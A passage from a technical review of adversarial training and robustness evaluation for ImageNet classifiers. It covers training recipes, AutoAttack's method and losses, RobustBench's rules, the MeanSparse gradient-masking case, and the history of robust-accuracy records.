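| CutMix strength | 1.0 | Same |
| Random Erasing | Probability 0.25 | Same |
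| Label smoothing | 0.1 | Same |
| Weight averaging | Decay 0.999 | Same |
| Stochastic depth | None | Same |
| Choice of checkpoint | Most robust on 4,000 held-out images under one-step APGD | Same, under ten-step APGD |

AdamW's β₁ and β₂ control how slowly its running averages of the gradients and squared gradients decay. ConvNeXt's standard recipe uses stochastic depth, which skips randomly chosen blocks during training, but Singh and colleagues turned it off.

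Their appendix does not give a strength for CutMix, so the 1.0 in the table is from ConvNeXt's ordinary recipe, which they followed closely for augmentation. The channel counts for the small stem follow from the width of ConvNeXt-T's first stage. Their paper also does not state APGD's first step size. The standard version starts at twice the radius, here 8/255, and halves the step when progress stalls, although two or three steps leave little room for this adjustment. With plain PGD, the user has to set the step size. Rebuffi and colleagues used 2.5/255 with two steps, and Wang and colleagues used 4/255 with three.

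The batch sizes suit eight A100 GPUs with 40 GB of memory, but 756 does not divide evenly by eight, so 752 or 760 is more practical. Two GPUs might fit a quarter of the small recipe's batch (348 images). By the linear scaling rule, the first peak learning rate to try would then be 0.00025.

### Changes for Swin and ViT

Liu and colleagues tested similar settings on a Swin-S with no pre-trained weights, running AutoAttack on 1,000 images. The plain version reached 48.7%. Adding RandAugment raised this to 49.7%, then MixUp to 54.9%, label smoothing to 55.4% and weight averaging to 55.6%. Only MixUp's gain of 5.2 points is clearly more than noise, and the gain from weight averaging amounts to two images. Someone simplifying a Swin recipe should therefore keep MixUp and can probably drop weight averaging.

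Weight decay did not help the Swin-S. Before weight averaging, robust accuracy was 55.4% without it, 54.4% at 0.05 and 53.7% at 0.1. The differences are small, but like Singh and colleagues' ablation, they give no reason to go above 0.05.

Starting from clean weights can shorten a Swin run a lot. Liu and colleagues started a Swin-B from ImageNet-21K weights, and by epoch 100 it was about as robust as the one trained from random weights. A 100-epoch run takes 0.8, compared with 2.4 for 300 epochs. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* also starts its Swin-B from public weights to shorten training.

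The type of pretraining matters, however:

| Network | Starting weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | Random | 76.6% | 57.3% |
| Swin-B | ImageNet-21K labels | 77.5% | 57.4% |
| Swin-B | SimMIM | 77.2% | 55.9% |
| ViT-B | Random | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ViT-B | CLIP | 69.0% | 42.8% |

Starting from SimMIM weights, which come from training a network to fill in hidden parts of images, did not speed up adversarial training. Starting from CLIP weights lowered robust accuracy by almost seven points. Liu and colleagues suggest that training had to rebuild much of what the CLIP image encoder had learned once it was separated from its text encoder. Weights from a network trained to predict class labels are the safer choice.

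For a ViT-B that doesn't start from clean weights, Rebuffi and colleagues' settings are the best-documented option. They differ from the list above in using 300 epochs, batches of 4,096 images, a weight decay of 0.3, stochastic depth of 0.1 and a slower weight average with a decay of 0.9999. Their base learning rate of 0.0001 becomes 0.0016 at that batch size if the scaling rule uses the usual reference of 256 images. Singh and colleagues' results are evidence against using the larger weight decay in a run that starts from clean weights.

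### Signs of failure during training

Most failures are easy to detect early by running PGD-10 on a fixed set of about 1,000 held-out images. Doing this every 200 batches adds little more than 1% to the compute, because each check takes roughly 11,000 passes, while 200 batches of the small recipe take about 835,000. The images should not be augmented, because accuracy is hard to interpret on blended images with mixed labels.

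A network that gives all 1,000 classes the same probability has a training loss of ln 1000, or about 6.91, with or without MixUp and label smoothing, so this is a useful reference value. With label smoothing of 0.1, the lowest possible loss is about 1.0, and mixed images raise this minimum further.

A network can have a gap between its accuracy under FGSM and PGD and still be robust. In Liu and colleagues' networks, the gap was 2 to 4 points for Swin-S and 13 to 17 points for Swin-B and ViT-B, and all of them remained robust under PGD-100. Only a sudden drop in PGD accuracy is a warning sign. Singh and colleagues say in their conference slides that their longer runs did not overfit, so if robust accuracy on held-out images falls late in a run meant to use their settings, it is worth first checking that the settings match.

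| Sign | What to log | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss stays near 6.91 (ln 1000) | Training loss and clean accuracy | Attack and heavy augmentation are too hard for random weights | Start from clean weights; if there are none, use light augmentation and a longer learning-rate warm-up |
| Adversarial accuracy is above clean accuracy | Both accuracies on the same held-out images | Label leaking from a single-step attack | Train with at least two attack steps |
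| Single-step accuracy is high but PGD accuracy is near zero | FGSM and PGD-10 accuracy every 200 batches | Catastrophic overfitting | Return to the last robust checkpoint and continue with two attack steps |
| The gap between training and test robustness widens late, and test robustness falls | PGD-10 accuracy on fixed training and held-out images | Robust overfitting | Keep the checkpoint that is most robust on held-out images |
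| Accuracy keeps falling steeply as the test attack takes more steps | Accuracy under 10, 100 and 1,000 PGD steps | Gradient masking, for example from mixed batches with batch normalisation | Train on adversarial images only |
| Robust accuracy levels off far below the published figure | PGD-10 accuracy and the overall size of the weights | Weight decay is too strong | Return to 0.05 |
| Loss jumps suddenly or becomes infinite | Loss and gradient norm for every batch | Learning rate is too high for the batch size | Return to an earlier checkpoint and lower the learning rate |

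## Measuring robust accuracy

Running PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images is enough to notice a failing training run, but a final result needs a stronger attack and more images. The standard choice is AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) and designed to work without tuning. Researchers who tested their own defences had often used a step size or loss that made the attack weak. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, and it lowered robust accuracy by more than ten points for 13 of them.

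An evaluation on ImageNet can follow these steps:

1. Choose the final weights and the test resolution using held-out images, before looking at any test result.
2. Load RobustBench's 5,000 validation images and resize and crop them to the test resolution.
3. Measure clean accuracy.
4. Run the standard version of AutoAttack with the ℓ∞ norm and radius 4/255.
5. Read AutoAttack's warnings, and look for any part of the network that blocks gradients. If there is one, write an attack adapted to it and run that as well.
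6. Count the images that the model classifies correctly under every attack, and divide by 5,000. Report the result with the attack, radius, image set and resolution.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

| Attack | What it searches for | Budget per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Any change that causes an error | 100 steps |
| APGD with targeted DLR | A change that leads to one chosen wrong class | 100 steps for each of nine classes |
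| Targeted FAB | The smallest change that leads to one chosen wrong class | 100 steps for each of nine classes |
| Square Attack | Any change that causes an error, using only the model's outputs | 5,000 queries |

APGD adds momentum to its steps, so each move is three quarters the new step and one quarter the previous move. In a 100-step run, it checks its progress after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size was not halved at the last check and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it returns to the best point found so far. This schedule lets APGD explore the allowed region with large steps before refining the best result with smaller ones.

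The second attack uses a different loss because cross-entropy can fail on a very confident network. When the probability of the correct class is almost exactly 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. A network can reach this state without being robust, since multiplying all its logits by 100 raises its confidence without changing any of its decisions. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was zero for nearly every pixel value, and dividing its logits by a constant made PGD work again.

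Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss does not depend on the scale of the logits:

$$\text{DLR}=\frac{\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_i is the logit of class i, y is the correct class, and z_(k) is the k-th highest logit. If the four highest logits are 8, 6, 3 and 1 and the first belongs to the correct class, the loss is (6 − 8)/(8 − 3) = −0.4. Multiplying every logit by 100 does not change the loss. The loss is positive only when the network misclassifies the image.

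AutoAttack uses a version that aims for a particular wrong class t:

$$\text{DLR}_t=\frac{z_t-z_y}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\right)}$$

The denominator has to change because the old one would make the loss constant when t is the third-highest class, leaving the attack no gradient to follow. With the example's logits, the old denominator would give (3 − 8)/(8 − 3) = −1 for that target, and the new one gives −5/6.

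The choice of loss mattered more than the step size in Croce and Hein's tests on 43 models. With cross-entropy loss, the best version of PGD with a fixed step size left an average robust accuracy of 54.8%. APGD, which adapts its step size, lowered this to 54.0% with the same loss and to 48.5% with the DLR loss.

FAB and Square Attack cover cases that APGD may miss. FAB searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, instead of maximising a loss within the radius, and it succeeds if the change it finds is small enough. Square Attack tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that increase the loss. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not affect it directly.

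### Why an image must survive all four

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) defines robust accuracy as the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change. One successful attack is enough to rule an image out, but an image that survives one attack may still fail under another. Each attack therefore gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and counting only the images that survive all of them gives the tightest bound available.

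AutoAttack runs its attacks one after another, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the previous attacks. In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 model classified 46 of 50 images correctly. APGD with cross-entropy fooled it on 19 of them, and APGD with DLR fooled it on one of the remaining 27. That left 26 of the 50 images, or 52%, correctly classified. Running the attacks in sequence saves time on weak models, because most images drop out early.

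### RobustBench's rules for ImageNet

The test takes too much computation to run routinely on all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. Croce and colleagues drew 5,000 at random and published their identifiers so that everyone could test on the same ones. The radius is 4/255 for every model. Models may use different input resolutions, because resolution counts as a design choice in the benchmark, like architecture.

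The leaderboard excludes three kinds of model:

- models whose gradients with respect to the image are generally zero, for example because they round the pixel values coarsely
- models with random elements, whose answer to the same image can vary
- models that solve an optimisation problem for each image they classify

Croce and colleagues argue that such designs mostly obstruct standard attacks without adding much robustness, and that no standard test yet works well for all of them. These rules make the ranking more reliable, but they also exclude any such design that really is robust.

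AutoAttack can still be too weak for a model that meets the rules, so the leaderboard has a second column for the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from any evaluation, including attacks by outside researchers. AutoAttack also prints a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points (ten images out of 5,000) after the gradient attacks. Such a drop is one of the signs of masked gradients that Athalye and colleagues listed.

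The model that prompted this warning, a CIFAR-10 network with an unusual activation function, had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered it to 18.5%, and restarting Square Attack 30 times lowered it to 7.4%. For ordinary adversarially trained networks, the two columns are nearly identical. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard lists eleven models that their developers also tested with the MultiTargeted attack, which gave robust accuracies at most 0.13 points lower than AutoAttack's.

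AutoAttack's randomness has a negligible effect on robust accuracy. When Croce and colleagues ran it four times on an ImageNet ResNet-18, the standard deviation was 0.01 points. Software versions matter more. Different releases of PyTorch and its image library changed clean accuracy on ImageNet by up to 0.16 points, or eight images, probably because they resize images slightly differently.

### How much weaker attacks overstate robustness

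Some models have results under both AutoAttack and a weaker attack. Reznik and colleagues report both results for four ImageNet networks on the same 1,000 images, and the table adds examples from other groups.

| Model | Weaker attack | Accuracy under it | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's Wide ResNet (CIFAR-10) | PGD-20 | 45.8% | 44.0% | 1.8 points |
| Wong's ResNet-50 | PGD-50, 10 restarts | 30.2% | 26.2% | 4.0 points |
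| Bai's ResNet-50 with ReLU | PGD-100 | 32.3% | 26.4% | 5.9 points |
| ResNet-101 | PGD-100 | 46.5% | 42.2% | 4.3 points |
| ViT-B | PGD-100 | 52.2% | 49.7% | 2.5 points |
| ConvNeXt-L | PGD-100 | 61.7% | 60.1% | 1.6 points |
| Swin-L | PGD-100 | 63.9% | 62.3% | 1.6 points |
| ConvNeXt-L | APGD, cross-entropy only | 60.3% | 58.5% | 1.8 points |
| RobArch-L | APGD, cross-entropy only | 52.2% | 48.9% | 3.3 points |

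The first two rows combine a paper's own result with RobustBench's later test of what appears to be the same network. Part of those differences may therefore come from the choice of images or small differences in the weights.

PGD-100 overstated robustness on ImageNet by 1.6 to 5.9 points compared with AutoAttack, and PGD-20 should overstate it by at least about as much. The difference was smaller for more robust models, so no fixed correction can convert PGD accuracy to AutoAttack accuracy. Weaker attacks can also understate the gap between two models. For example, Swin-L led ResNet-101 by 17.4 points under PGD-100 and by 20.1 under AutoAttack.

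AdvXL's ViT-H scored 68.2% under PGD-20 and 69.8% under AutoAttack, but the AutoAttack result comes from a version that went through a further stage of training on larger images. The two scores cannot be compared, so they do not contradict the previous point.

For a quick test, changing the loss helps more than adding steps. Croce and colleagues ran APGD with the targeted DLR loss for only 20 steps on each of three target classes, and the result differed from the full evaluation by less than 0.5 points on average. These were CIFAR-10 models, though, and three target classes cover a far smaller share of the possible errors on ImageNet.

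### Sampling error

A robust accuracy measured on 5,000 images would be slightly different on another 5,000. Its standard error for an accuracy p on n images is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side. For an accuracy of 71%:

| Test images | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±12.6 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.3 points |
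| 50,000 | ±0.4 points |

Wang and colleagues reported 71.0% for AdvXL's largest model, and Wu and colleagues later reported 71.54% for theirs. The difference, about half a point, is well within the uncertainty of either result. If the two groups had used separate sets of 5,000 images, the interval for the difference would be ±1.8 points.

A paired comparison is more precise because it uses the same images for both models. Some images are easy for nearly every model and others are hard, and a sample with many easy images raises both scores. Only the images on which the models disagree contain information about which is better. If b images survive only with the first model and c only with the second, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of

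$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose only the newer model classified 220 of the images correctly under attack, and only the older model did so for another 193, which gives the reported lead of 0.54 points. The interval would then be ±0.8 points, less than half as wide as before, but the lead would still not be clear. The lead would be clear only if the models disagreed on fewer than about 190 of the 5,000 images. If their failures were unrelated, two models with this accuracy would disagree on about 2,060.

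Papers usually report only totals, which are not enough for this calculation. Anyone with both models' weights can save each model's result on every image and compare the two sets.

Confidence intervals are √5, or about 2.2, times as wide for results on 1,000 images as for results on 5,000. This is enough to explain why Liu and colleagues' B and L models scored 1.0 to 2.7 points higher on their 1,000 images than on RobustBench's 5,000.

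These intervals reflect only the variation from the choice of test images. Retraining the network with a different random seed adds variation that a paired comparison of two trained models does not measure.

### MeanSparse and the limits of AutoAttack

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, modified networks that had already gone through adversarial training. Before each activation function, they inserted an operator that removes small variations around the average:

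$$a_{\text{out}}=\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a_{\text{in}}-\mu|\le\alpha\sigma\\ a_{\text{in}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of one channel's values over the training set, and α controls the width of the affected band. With μ = 0.5, σ = 1 and α = 0.2, values between 0.3 and 0.7 become 0.5, and values outside that range stay the same. Amini and colleagues reasoned that small variations around the mean carry little information about the correct class but can help an attacker. They reported that the operator raised Swin-L's AutoAttack accuracy on ImageNet from 59.56% to 62.12%, a record at the time, with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

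The operator also masks gradients. Its output is constant inside the band, so its slope there is zero and no gradient passes back through it. The gradient used by an attack therefore doesn't reflect the sudden change in output that would come from raising a value from 0.6 to 0.8.

Amini and colleagues acknowledged the masking but argued that it did not explain the whole gain. With α = 0.2, a small CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under Square Attack, which does not use gradients, rose from 57.4% to 60.3%. They also wrote an adaptive attack that penalised changes to the values inside the band. Accuracy fell from 53.9% under PGD-50 to 53.6% under this attack, still above the original network's 51.6%. But the attack avoided the blocked values and did not restore their gradients.

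A more effective attack uses backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a technique from Athalye and colleagues. It keeps the operator in the forward pass, so the network's outputs are unchanged. In the backward pass, it replaces the operator with a function that has a useful slope, such as the identity function. RobustBench's best known figures for the CIFAR models come from APGD with this replacement.

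| Network | Original | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Wide ResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Swin-L, ImageNet | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 58.48% | – | 58.22% |

The CIFAR-100 figures come from RobustBench's leaderboard, and the last column for ImageNet comes from the model list of Croce and colleagues. They do not name the attack in that list, but its CIFAR-10 entries match the best known figures, so the ImageNet entries probably do too.

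All five networks scored lower than the originals. On ImageNet, the differences are 32 images for Swin-L and 13 for ConvNeXt-L. These are too small to establish that the operator does harm, but the reported gain of 2.6 points disappeared.

Square Attack is the part of AutoAttack meant to catch gradient masking, but it is much weaker than APGD on a network with usable gradients. Amini's original small network had 57.4% accuracy under Square Attack and 49.1% under APGD. Masking that hides a few points of vulnerability can therefore go undetected. The search for α probably made this problem worse, because it selected for the highest measured robustness and so could favour values that obstructed the attack.

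RobustBench lists another large gap for a CIFAR-10 model with a neural ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation. AutoAttack alone gave a robust accuracy of 71.28%, and adding APGD examples transferred from the model's base network lowered this to 64.20%. Anyone who adds a component to a robust network can run the same check by attacking the original network and testing whether the examples also fool the modified one.

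### Testing at a higher resolution

Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B with a ConvStem reached 56.1% robust accuracy at 224×224 pixels and 57.3% at 256×256 with no further training. Both tests used the same weights and images, so the results can be compared image by image. The gain of about 60 images would be statistically significant unless the outcome differed between the two tests on roughly 900 images or more.

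The larger images take 31% more compute per prediction. This is still worthwhile because the result is close to the 57.7% that the ConvNeXt-L with a ConvStem reaches at 224×224 pixels. The ConvNeXt-L needs about twice the compute of the smaller network.

The attack can still change every value by the full 4/255, so the gain does not come from a smaller radius. For ℓ2 attacks, the same radius spread over a larger image allows 12.5% less change per value, which makes results at different resolutions harder to compare.

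RobustBench permits any resolution, so two entries can differ by a point or more because of resolution alone. A comparison of training methods should use one resolution for all models. Someone who only wants the most robust classifier can try several resolutions on held-out images and keep the best.

### Proposals to supplement attacks

Some recent proposals address problems that a stronger attack would not solve. In 2025, Pan, Tang and colleagues raised the concern that generated training images resemble the test images. Addressing it requires different test images. Reznik and colleagues recommend measuring agreement with human judgement separately from robustness. They made their test pictures with an evolutionary search that needs no gradients, so gradient masking cannot distort the result. They tested the four networks used to make the pictures and 17 other models from RobustBench. The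 17 models agreed with individual participants on 67.3% of the pictures on average, while participants agreed with one another on 81.3%.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, propose Structural Gradient Alignment (SGA), a measure that involves no attack. It is based on the hypothesis that a robust model's gradients follow the visible structure of an image, while a weaker model's are more scattered. For each of a few unlabelled images, SGA computes one gradient with respect to the pixels, reduces both the image and the gradient to edge maps, and scores how well the maps match.

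Across 38 image classifiers and vision-language models, SGA ranked 83.7% of model pairs in the same order as attack-based tests, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. It scored 14 classifiers, using ten images for each, in 18 seconds on one H100 GPU. AutoAttack took 5.4 hours to test one model, the Swin-L with MeanSparse, on 1,000 images. At that rate, RobustBench's 5,000 images would take about 27 hours.

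SGA's speed makes it attractive for sorting through many checkpoints, but it ranks about one pair of models in six differently from the attacks, so it is poorly suited to comparing models that are nearly equal. It also doesn't measure accuracy at a stated radius, and because it relies on the model's gradients, masking could distort it too. Wang, Luo and colleagues present it as a first screening, followed by attacks or formal verification where needed.

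## Robust accuracy records and what raised them

The best published robust accuracy on ImageNet, measured with AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, rose from 29.2% in 2019 to 71.5% in 2025. The table includes every model that set a record and a few that are often compared with them. "Leaderboard" means the robust accuracy appears in the list of models kept by Croce and colleagues, and "developers" means it comes from the developers' own test. Dashes mark details that the list or the paper's abstract does not give.

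| Published | Model | Weights | Data beyond ImageNet-1K | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source of robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | ResNet-50 (Robustness library) | 25 million | None | 62.6% | 29.2% | Leaderboard |
| 2020 | ResNet-50 | 25 million | None | 64.0% | 35.0% | Leaderboard |
| 2020 | Wide ResNet-50-2 | 69 million | None | 68.5% | 38.1% | Leaderboard |
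| September 2022 | XCiT-L12 | 104 million | None | 73.8% | 47.6% | Leaderboard |
| 2022 | ViT-B | 87 million | None | 76.6% | 53.5% | Developers |
| February 2023 | Swin-L | 197 million | None | 78.9% | 59.6% | Leaderboard |
| 2023 | ConvNeXt-B with ConvStem | 89 million | None | 75.2% | 56.3% | Developers |
| December 2023 | Swin-L with MIMIR | 197 million | – | 78.6% | 59.7% | Leaderboard |
| 2024 | AdvXL ViT-g | 1,013 million | DataComp-1B | 83.9% | 71.0% | Developers |
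| October 2025 | Model trained with generated images | – | Generated images | – | 71.5% | Developers |

The ConvNeXt-B never held the overall record. Singh and colleagues compared its 56.3% with the ViT-B's 53.5% and treated the paper that introduced the robust Swin-L as concurrent work. The leaderboard lists their two-step version of the ConvNeXt-B at 56.1%.

The last row comes from Wu and colleagues, whose abstract names AutoAttack but not the radius, which is presumably the usual 4/255.

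### Claims measured in other ways

Several well-known results are as high as those in the table but come from different tests.

| Model | Reported accuracy | Test | Reason for leaving it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 with feature denoising, 2018 | 55.7% | Targeted PGD-10 at 16/255 | Different goal and radius |
| ResNet-152 trained for a small γ, 2019 | 47% | The group's own untargeted attacks at 4/255, on 1,000 images | Predates AutoAttack |
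| EfficientNet-L1 with smooth activations, 2020 | 58.6% | PGD-200 at 4/255 | Weaker attack |
| Swin-L, 2023 | 62.3% | AutoAttack on 1,000 random images | Different, apparently easier images |
| Swin-L with MeanSparse, 2024 | 62.1% | AutoAttack | Best known accuracy is 58.9% |

EfficientNet-L1 is the most important omission. Reznik and colleagues report that 21 ImageNet networks scored 1.1 to 6.0 points higher under PGD-100 than under AutoAttack. If the gap is similar for EfficientNet-L1, it would have scored between about 52.6% and 57.5% under AutoAttack in 2020, well above the 47.6% that counted as the record two years later. The table therefore probably understates how robust the best models were in 2020 and exaggerates the rise in 2022 and 2023.

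The MeanSparse result that Amini and colleagues presented as a record was one only relative to the leaderboard. AdvXL, published the same year, had already reached a far higher 71.0%.

### What the leaderboard has checked

In a copy of the model list from August 2025, the Swin-L with MIMIR came first with 59.68% robust accuracy. MIMIR, like SimMIM, has the network fill in hidden parts of images. The model beat the original Swin-L by six of the 5,000 test images. Reznik and colleagues tested the MIMIR version on a separate set of 1,000 images, where the original Swin-L led by nine (62.3% against 61.4%). There is no good evidence that either is more robust.

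The top seven models on the list are within two points of one another, and five of the top six are either the large Swin and ConvNeXt models from Liu and colleagues or models built on them.

Neither AdvXL nor the model from Wu and colleagues is on the list. The full leaderboard contains a few more models than the downloadable collection, so a model missing from the list could still be on the leaderboard. However, Reznik and colleagues took the 24 highest-ranked models from the leaderboard in February 2025, and they match the first 24 on the list, so AdvXL was evidently missing from the leaderboard at that time. In the same August copy, the last change to RobustBench's code repository was in March 2025, seven months before Wu and colleagues published their result.

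The leaderboard's maintainers do not necessarily run the tests themselves. They ask developers to run the standard benchmark program and submit the results with the model's weights, which allow other people to check the figures. Reznik and colleagues report AutoAttack results on their 1,000 images for 19 of the listed models. Every model scored between 0.5 and 2.8 points higher than on the leaderboard, which suggests that the smaller set is somewhat easier. If a leaderboard figure were badly wrong, that model's difference would have stood out from the others, and none did.

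The highest robust accuracy on the leaderboard was thus 59.7%, and the highest published figure is 71.5%. The evidence for the 12-point difference comes from two groups' own evaluations. A large error seems unlikely for AdvXL because Wang and colleagues used the standard attack and image set, and their network is a plain vision transformer, whereas the large overestimates on RobustBench involved unusual components that obstructed gradients. The network's weights are public, so anyone with enough compute could repeat the test. This would take roughly three weeks on one H100 GPU at the speed that *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* recorded for a Swin-L, assuming test images of 336×336 pixels.

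### Dividing up the gain

Robust accuracy rose by 36 points from the 2020 ResNet-50 to AdvXL's ViT-g. One way to break down this gain is to compare intermediate models, each differing as little as possible from the one before.

| Step | Robust accuracy | Gain | What mainly changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem | 35.0% to 50.2% | 15.2 points | Recipe and architecture |
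| ConvNeXt-T to ConvNeXt-B, both with ConvStem | 50.2% to 56.3% | 6.1 points | Size |
| ConvNeXt-B with ConvStem to Swin-L | 56.3% to 59.6% | 3.3 points | Size, with a change of architecture |
| Swin-L to AdvXL ViT-g | 59.6% to 71.0% | 11.4 points | Data and length of training, with size, architecture and resolution |

By this count, changes in recipe and architecture together added about 15 points, larger models about 9, and web-scale training about 11. The split depends on which intermediate models are compared, so each step needs checking against more closely matched models.

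**Size.** The evidence is most consistent here, because several groups trained small and large versions of the same network.

| Networks | Weights (millions) | Gain in robust accuracy | Gain per doubling of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 to XCiT-L12 | 26 to 104 | 5.8 points | 2.9 points |
| RobArch-S to RobArch-L | 26 to 104 | 4.8 points | 2.4 points |
| ConvNeXt-T to ConvNeXt-B, with ConvStem, 50 epochs | 29 to 89 | 6.9 points | 4.2 points |
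| ConvNeXt-B to ConvNeXt-L, standard stem | 89 to 198 | 2.7 points | 2.3 points |
| Swin-B to Swin-L | 88 to 197 | 3.4 points | 2.9 points |
| Swin-B to Swin-L, with MIMIR | 88 to 197 | 3.8 points | 3.2 points |
| ViT-H to ViT-g, web images | 629 to 1,013 | 1.2 points | 1.7 points |

Swin-L has about eight times as many weights as ResNet-50, or three doublings. At 2.3 to 4.2 points per doubling, size would account for roughly 7 to 12 points of the 25-point gap between them. The 9 points attributed to size in the step-by-step count fall within that range.

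The effects of recipe and architecture are much harder to separate. Singh and colleagues' most basic recipe, with random starting weights, random crops and 50 epochs, brought a standard ConvNeXt-T to 37.1% robust accuracy, only two points above the 2020 ResNet-50. Attributing those two points to the architecture would leave the remaining 13 to the recipe and the new stem. But the basic recipe was probably weaker than the one used for the ResNet-50, so this comparison underestimates the architecture's effect.

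Changing the architecture first gives nearly the opposite answer. RobArch-S, which is about the same size as ResNet-50, reached 44.1% robust accuracy when trained from random weights with standard PGD. By this comparison, architecture would account for 9 of the 15 points and the recipe for the other 6. Replacing ReLU with GELU alone also raised the accuracy of Bai's ResNet-50 under AutoAttack by 9 points.

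The two factors also depend on each other. The leaderboard includes a Swin-B and a ViT-B that Mo and colleagues trained in 2022, and later groups trained the same architectures with much better recipes.

| Architecture | Mo and colleagues, 2022 | Later result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 38.3% | 56.2% | 17.9 points |
| ViT-B | 34.4% | 53.5% | 19.1 points |

These gains are larger than the step from ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-T, but they overstate what better recipes added to the record, because Mo's models were well behind the best of their time. Mo's Swin-B only matched the 2020 Wide ResNet-50-2, which has fewer weights. A newer architecture brought almost no benefit without a suitable recipe, so any exact split of the credit between architecture and recipe would be arbitrary.

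Among the best recent models, the choice of architecture matters little, as the narrow gaps between Swin and ConvNeXt show.

**Data and length of training.** AdvXL's largest gain came with its web images. Its ViT-H reached 54.9% under PGD-20 when trained on ImageNet-1K alone and 68.2% when trained with DataComp-1B, a gain of 13.3 points. The larger transformer would not have set a record without the added data, because 54.9% is almost five points below Swin-L's accuracy under AutoAttack, which is a harder test than PGD-20.

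That comparison keeps the architecture fixed but changes both the data and the number of images shown, which rose twentyfold. Only one comparison changes the data alone, and in it a ViT-L gained 1.4 points from ImageNet-21K. Training longer then added 2.2 points, whereas longer training on ImageNet-1K had brought diminishing returns. The main benefit of a larger dataset may therefore be that it makes longer training worthwhile, in which case the gain cannot be divided between data and training length.

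A ConvNeXt-L gained 1.7 points just from being tested on larger images, so higher resolution probably contributed one or two of AdvXL's points.

Wu and colleagues used generated images but also made their model larger, so we don't know how much the images contributed to the 71.5%. According to Pan and colleagues, generated images can also raise a score by resembling the test images.

### Whether progress has slowed

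Growth in the robust accuracy record appears to have slowed sharply. The record rose by 12 points between September 2022 and February 2023, and by another 11.4 with AdvXL in 2024. The next increase in the table, in October 2025, was half a point, which is too small to distinguish from sampling error.

The leaderboard is a poor guide to this question. Its highest accuracy rose by only 0.12 points between the original Swin-L and the MIMIR version, which misleadingly suggests that progress stopped in early 2023, just before the largest single increase in the table. The lack of a newer entry is not reliable evidence of a slowdown either, since the last two records never appeared on the leaderboard.

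The small increase in 2025 also came with a change in method. According to Wu and colleagues, earlier attempts to use synthetic data on ImageNet had brought limited improvements. Using generated images to help match a model trained on more than a billion web images is an advance, even if the accuracy is almost the same.

Robust accuracy showed no sign of a fixed limit in AdvXL's runs. It has less room left to rise, however, because a model's robust accuracy cannot exceed its clean accuracy, which is 83.9% for ViT-g. Another 11-point increase in robust accuracy would leave ViT-g with almost no errors caused by the attack alone.

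Compute is a more immediate obstacle. From Swin-L to ViT-g, robust accuracy rose by about 3.2 points for each doubling of training compute, but from ViT-H to ViT-g it rose by only about 1.8. At these rates, five more points would take three to seven times the compute of ViT-g, which already took about as much as 30 of the 250-epoch ConvNeXt-B runs. Few groups can pay for such a run, so a year or two without a clear new record is only weak evidence that the method has stopped improving.

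## Clean accuracy, other norms and larger perturbations

Robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 measures robustness to one type of perturbation up to one maximum size. Most images that reach a deployed classifier are unaltered, and an attacker can use a different norm or radius from the one used in training.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually report a robust model's clean accuracy without saying how accurate the same network would be after ordinary training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, calculated this difference for 186 RobustBench models, 30 of them for ImageNet:

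$$\Delta_{\text{clean}}=\text{clean accuracy of the robust model}-\text{accuracy of an ordinary model}$$

The result depends heavily on which ordinary model is used. Bunzel tried several, mostly from Papers with Code, a site that collects published results.

| Ordinary model for ImageNet | Its accuracy | Mean difference for the 30 robust models |
|---|---|---|
| Best on the leaderboard | 91.0% | −17.9 points |
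| Best by the year of the robust model | 91.0% (median) | −17.8 points |
| Median of the leaderboard | 82.6% | −9.5 points |
| Same architecture | 83.1% (median) | −8.5 points |

The last row comes closest to isolating the loss in clean accuracy from adversarial training itself. Individual differences ranged from −20.5 to +0.4 points. The largest loss is probably that of Wong's ResNet-50, which trained for only 15 epochs. At the larger radius of 8/255, the mean losses for matched architectures were 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100.

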